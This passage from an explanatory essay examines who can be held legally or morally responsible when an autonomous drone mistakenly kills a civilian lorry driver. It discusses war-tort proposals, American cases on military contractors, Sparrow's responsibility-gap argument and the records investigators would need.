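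It may be harder to show that the state breached an obligation. Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that critics misunderstand the ban on making civilians the object of an attack when they infer a violation from an autonomous weapon's inability to tell targets apart reliably. If an honest error is not itself a violation, the driver's government would have to find some other fault, such as that the army never tested the software on covered lorries, or launched the drone on market day without checking the traffic. If the army had taken every feasible precaution, it might owe nothing.

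The driver's family cannot take the state to the International Court of Justice, which hears only disputes between states. Their government would have to bring the case, and the court could hear it only if the other state had accepted its authority. Iran brought such a case over the airliner that the Vincennes shot down in 1988, and set out its claim in *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990). The two governments settled in 1996, so the court never ruled on whether the crew's mistake had broken international law.

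### Crootof's "war torts"

A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, such as injury by a careless driver. In *War Torts*, the American legal scholar Crootof (2016) proposes an international equivalent for autonomous weapons, under which states would be liable for serious violations of the law of war even if nobody committed them intentionally or recklessly. She compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when machines accidentally injured many people and courts responded by developing modern tort law. She considers a ban on autonomous weapons unlikely and possibly harmful, so she would rather make states pay for the damage.

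Crootof also argues for strict liability, under which a state would have to pay even if no one proved it had been careless. Suppose an army launches 10,000 drones a month, one in 2,000 kills a civilian by mistake, and the army owes $200,000 for each death. It would pay $1 million a month for five deaths, or $100 per drone launched. Software that halved the mistakes would save $50 per drone, so the army would have a financial reason to buy it at any price below that.

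The same calculation shows a weakness of the idea. If each drone costs $1,000, an army could treat the extra 10% as a price for killing civilians and change nothing. Human Rights Watch objects to no-fault compensation mainly because paying victims without assigning blame doesn't condemn the killing or do enough to deter the next one. It also doubts that these weapons benefit society enough to justify such a scheme, which governments use for vaccines. These are good reasons not to let compensation replace criminal trials, but weaker reasons to refuse it where no trial would take place anyway.

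A more practical objection is that states would have to agree to pay. Crootof acknowledges that governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border environmental damage, and that few have entered into force. Armed forces sometimes pay voluntarily. Human Rights Watch mentions American condolence payments in Iraq and Afghanistan, and a German decision to pay $500,000 to victims of a bombing in Afghanistan. A state can use such payments to help a family without admitting fault, but it can also refuse to make them.

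It may also seem arbitrary to compensate a family whose relative died through a robot's mistake, when a neighbour whose relative died through a pilot's mistake gets nothing. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) addresses this by extending the idea beyond autonomous weapons. It notes that under present law nobody is liable for unintended harm from a lawful act of war, however many civilians it hurts. The extension also matters for the lorry driver, because if Wood is right about honest errors, the driver's death might not count as a "serious violation", and the 2016 version would then not cover it.

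### Why suits in American courts tend to fail

If the drone belonged to the United States, the family might try to sue the government or the manufacturer there. Relatives of some of the people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 tried both, accusing the Navy of operating the Vincennes negligently and several companies of designing its Aegis air-defence system badly. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

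People can sue the American government only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of negligence but excludes claims that arise from combat "during time of war". The judges held that the exclusion applied to the undeclared fighting in the Gulf, whether or not the crew had been careful, because it depended on "the nature of the act and not the manner of its performance".

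The Ninth Circuit gave three reasons for keeping negligence law out of combat. First, Congress did not want fear of lawsuits to make soldiers cautious. Second, war has so many innocent victims that it would make little sense to compensate only those harmed by negligence. Third, few Americans would want to punish their own troops for actions taken to save their lives. The first and third reasons fit a captain who has minutes to decide, but hardly fit the engineers who designed his displays in an office years earlier.

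The judges nevertheless protected the companies too, reasoning that neither the government nor its suppliers owed a duty of care to people the American military used force against. The court therefore never had to decide whether Aegis, which displayed altitude poorly, was badly designed. One judge noted that the United States had paid the passengers' estates while taking care not to admit wrongdoing.

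The lorry driver's family would face further obstacles, because the Act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims about policy choices, which could include the choice of a weapon. American soldiers have had trouble too. Human Rights Watch cites a 1993 case in which a court protected the maker of a missile that had hit friendly forces during the Gulf War.

Manufacturers have another protection, the government contractor defence. The Supreme Court established it in 1988 in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, after a Marine pilot survived a helicopter crash but drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Congressional Research Service's *Are State Tort Claims Against Military Contractors Preempted?* (2025) sets out the three conditions. A supplier is not liable for a design defect if

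- the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
- the equipment met them, and
- the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The court reasoned that the government chooses its own designs and that suppliers would pass the cost of lawsuits on to it. The defence still ends cases, and in 2019 it defeated a suit over a Marine Osprey aircraft that crashed after an engine took in sand, according to Mondaq's *The Ninth Circuit Upholds Dismissal of Marine Helicopter Crash Suit*.

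The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the protection for contractors in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A suicide bomber employed under a contract with Fluor had badly injured an American soldier at a base in Afghanistan, and the Army found that the company had not supervised the bomber as its contract required. The court voted six to three to let the soldier's suit go ahead, holding that a contractor is protected only if the government directed the very conduct at issue. It also noted that the *Boyle* defence would generally not cover a stock model or a defect that the government's specifications did not address.

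Suppose the army ordered drone software that could recognise lorries, and the company trained it on pictures that included no canvas-covered lorries. The company's defence would be weak, because the army did not ask for that gap. But if the army had approved a detector that wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles, the drone that killed the driver may have met its specification exactly, and the company could argue that the government had accepted the risk.

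Even after *Hencely*, the family could lose. The majority did not discuss *Koohi*, so it is unclear whether a weapon's maker owes any duty of care to the people it is used against. The family would also need experts to find the defect, and the government might withhold the evidence as a state secret. Congress could restore the wider protection, an option described in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). Companies are likely to reconsider what they charge for the risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026).

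### Can anybody fairly take the blame?

In the 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that the problem is moral as well as legal. He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then asks who that could be when a machine with sophisticated artificial intelligence chooses the wrong target.

It seems unfair to blame the programmers if they told the army about the weapon's limits, or if the weapon learned to do something they could not have predicted. The commander can answer for an ordinary shell that lands off target. But the more the machine selects its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the person who launched it. The machine cannot take the blame because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

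One reply is that the commander is to blame for choosing to take the risk, just as a person who releases a dangerous dog into a crowd is to blame even though they cannot predict whom it will bite. This argument works well for a commander who knew the drone was unreliable or did not bother to find out, but badly for one who studied honestly reported test results and launched a drone that seemed safer than artillery.

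Heller argues that people decide what a weapon will attack, because it follows the targeting rules they gave it, so the machine itself chooses nothing. This is mostly true of the lorry drone, whose software stays fixed and whose target list somebody wrote. Sparrow himself compared the autonomous weapons of 2007 to other long-range weapons and aimed his argument at more sophisticated machines. His argument would be stronger for a drone that kept learning after its tests. But even with the lorry drone's fixed software, nobody decided that canvas-covered farm lorries should count as military, and the people who wrote the target list may have done nothing wrong.

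The philosopher Vincent Müller, whom Heller quotes, instead attacks Sparrow's principle that somebody must be responsible for every killing. He thinks it is unworkable, and that rare exceptions do not by themselves justify a ban. Suppose soldiers would kill 30 civilians by mistake in a campaign, ten of them through blameworthy carelessness, while drones would kill ten and leave nobody to blame. Sparrow's principle seems to favour the soldiers even though they would kill 20 more civilians, which is hard to accept. But Müller's reply depends on drones being safer and on deaths with nobody to blame being rare, and nobody has yet shown either for drones that search for vehicles among civilian traffic.

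### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, somebody often does get the blame. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure he had little control over, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it.

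Suppose the lorry drone had sent video to the sergeant, and he had 12 seconds to notice the mistake and abort. The abort button would have done little to save the driver. But it would have made the sergeant look responsible, because an inquiry that could pause the recording might easily conclude that he should have seen that it was a farmer's lorry.

The Navy's first response to the McCain collision fits this pattern, as does the reprimand an Army board recommended after the F/A-18 shootdown. But neither the British inquiry nor US Central Command singled out the Patriot crew for the loss of the Tornado. Blaming the operator is therefore common but not universal. It is also compatible with Sparrow's argument, because an army may punish someone even when nobody deserves it.

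### The records an investigation needs

To assign blame fairly, investigators need evidence that can distinguish an operator's mistake from a software fault. The table lists the evidence they would want in the lorry case.

| Record | What it could show | Whose responsibility it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and mission limits | What the captain meant to attack, where and for how long | The captain |
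| Target categories loaded before launch | Whether somebody had included civilian types of lorry | The sergeant or whoever prepared the list |
| Flight log | Whether the drone stayed inside its limits, and whether a part failed | The maker or the maintenance crew |
| Camera pictures and the software's scores | What the software classified as a military lorry, and how confidently | The maker, and anybody who was watching |
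| Exact software version | Whether the same picture produces the same mistake again | The maker |
| Test results and earlier accident reports | Who already knew about the fault | The maker, the captain and the state |

Investigators can easily overlook which version of the software was running during the attack. If the company has since updated it, they may test the new version, find that it recognises the lorry correctly, and wrongly conclude that the fault lay elsewhere. Laurie Blank, a law professor cited by Responsible Statecraft, points out that people can also introduce a classification error while training the software, years before a strike. By the time the error kills somebody, investigators may struggle to trace it to its source.

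Heller expects digital records to make some crimes easier to prove, since an order to attack civilians would probably leave a trace in the system, while a rifle keeps no such record. But a one-way drone destroys much of the evidence (the readable computer at Zaporizhzhia was a lucky exception), and the army under investigation usually holds the rest.

In September 2026, states dropped provisions on traceability and explainability from the Geneva text. According to IANS, these were meant to help people understand how a system had reached a targeting decision and determine who was responsible. In an April summary, the chair of the talks had also asked for a responsible chain of command and for weapons whose effects people could adequately anticipate, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. A chain of command identifies who gave the order, but without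 records of what the software detected, it does not establish whether that person could have foreseen the result.

The text was not yet binding, so the deletion removed only a possible future duty. Any army can still keep these records voluntarily. Before each launch, it could store the software version, target list and mission limits on a computer at its base, where the explosion would not destroy them and the enemy would be less likely to find them.
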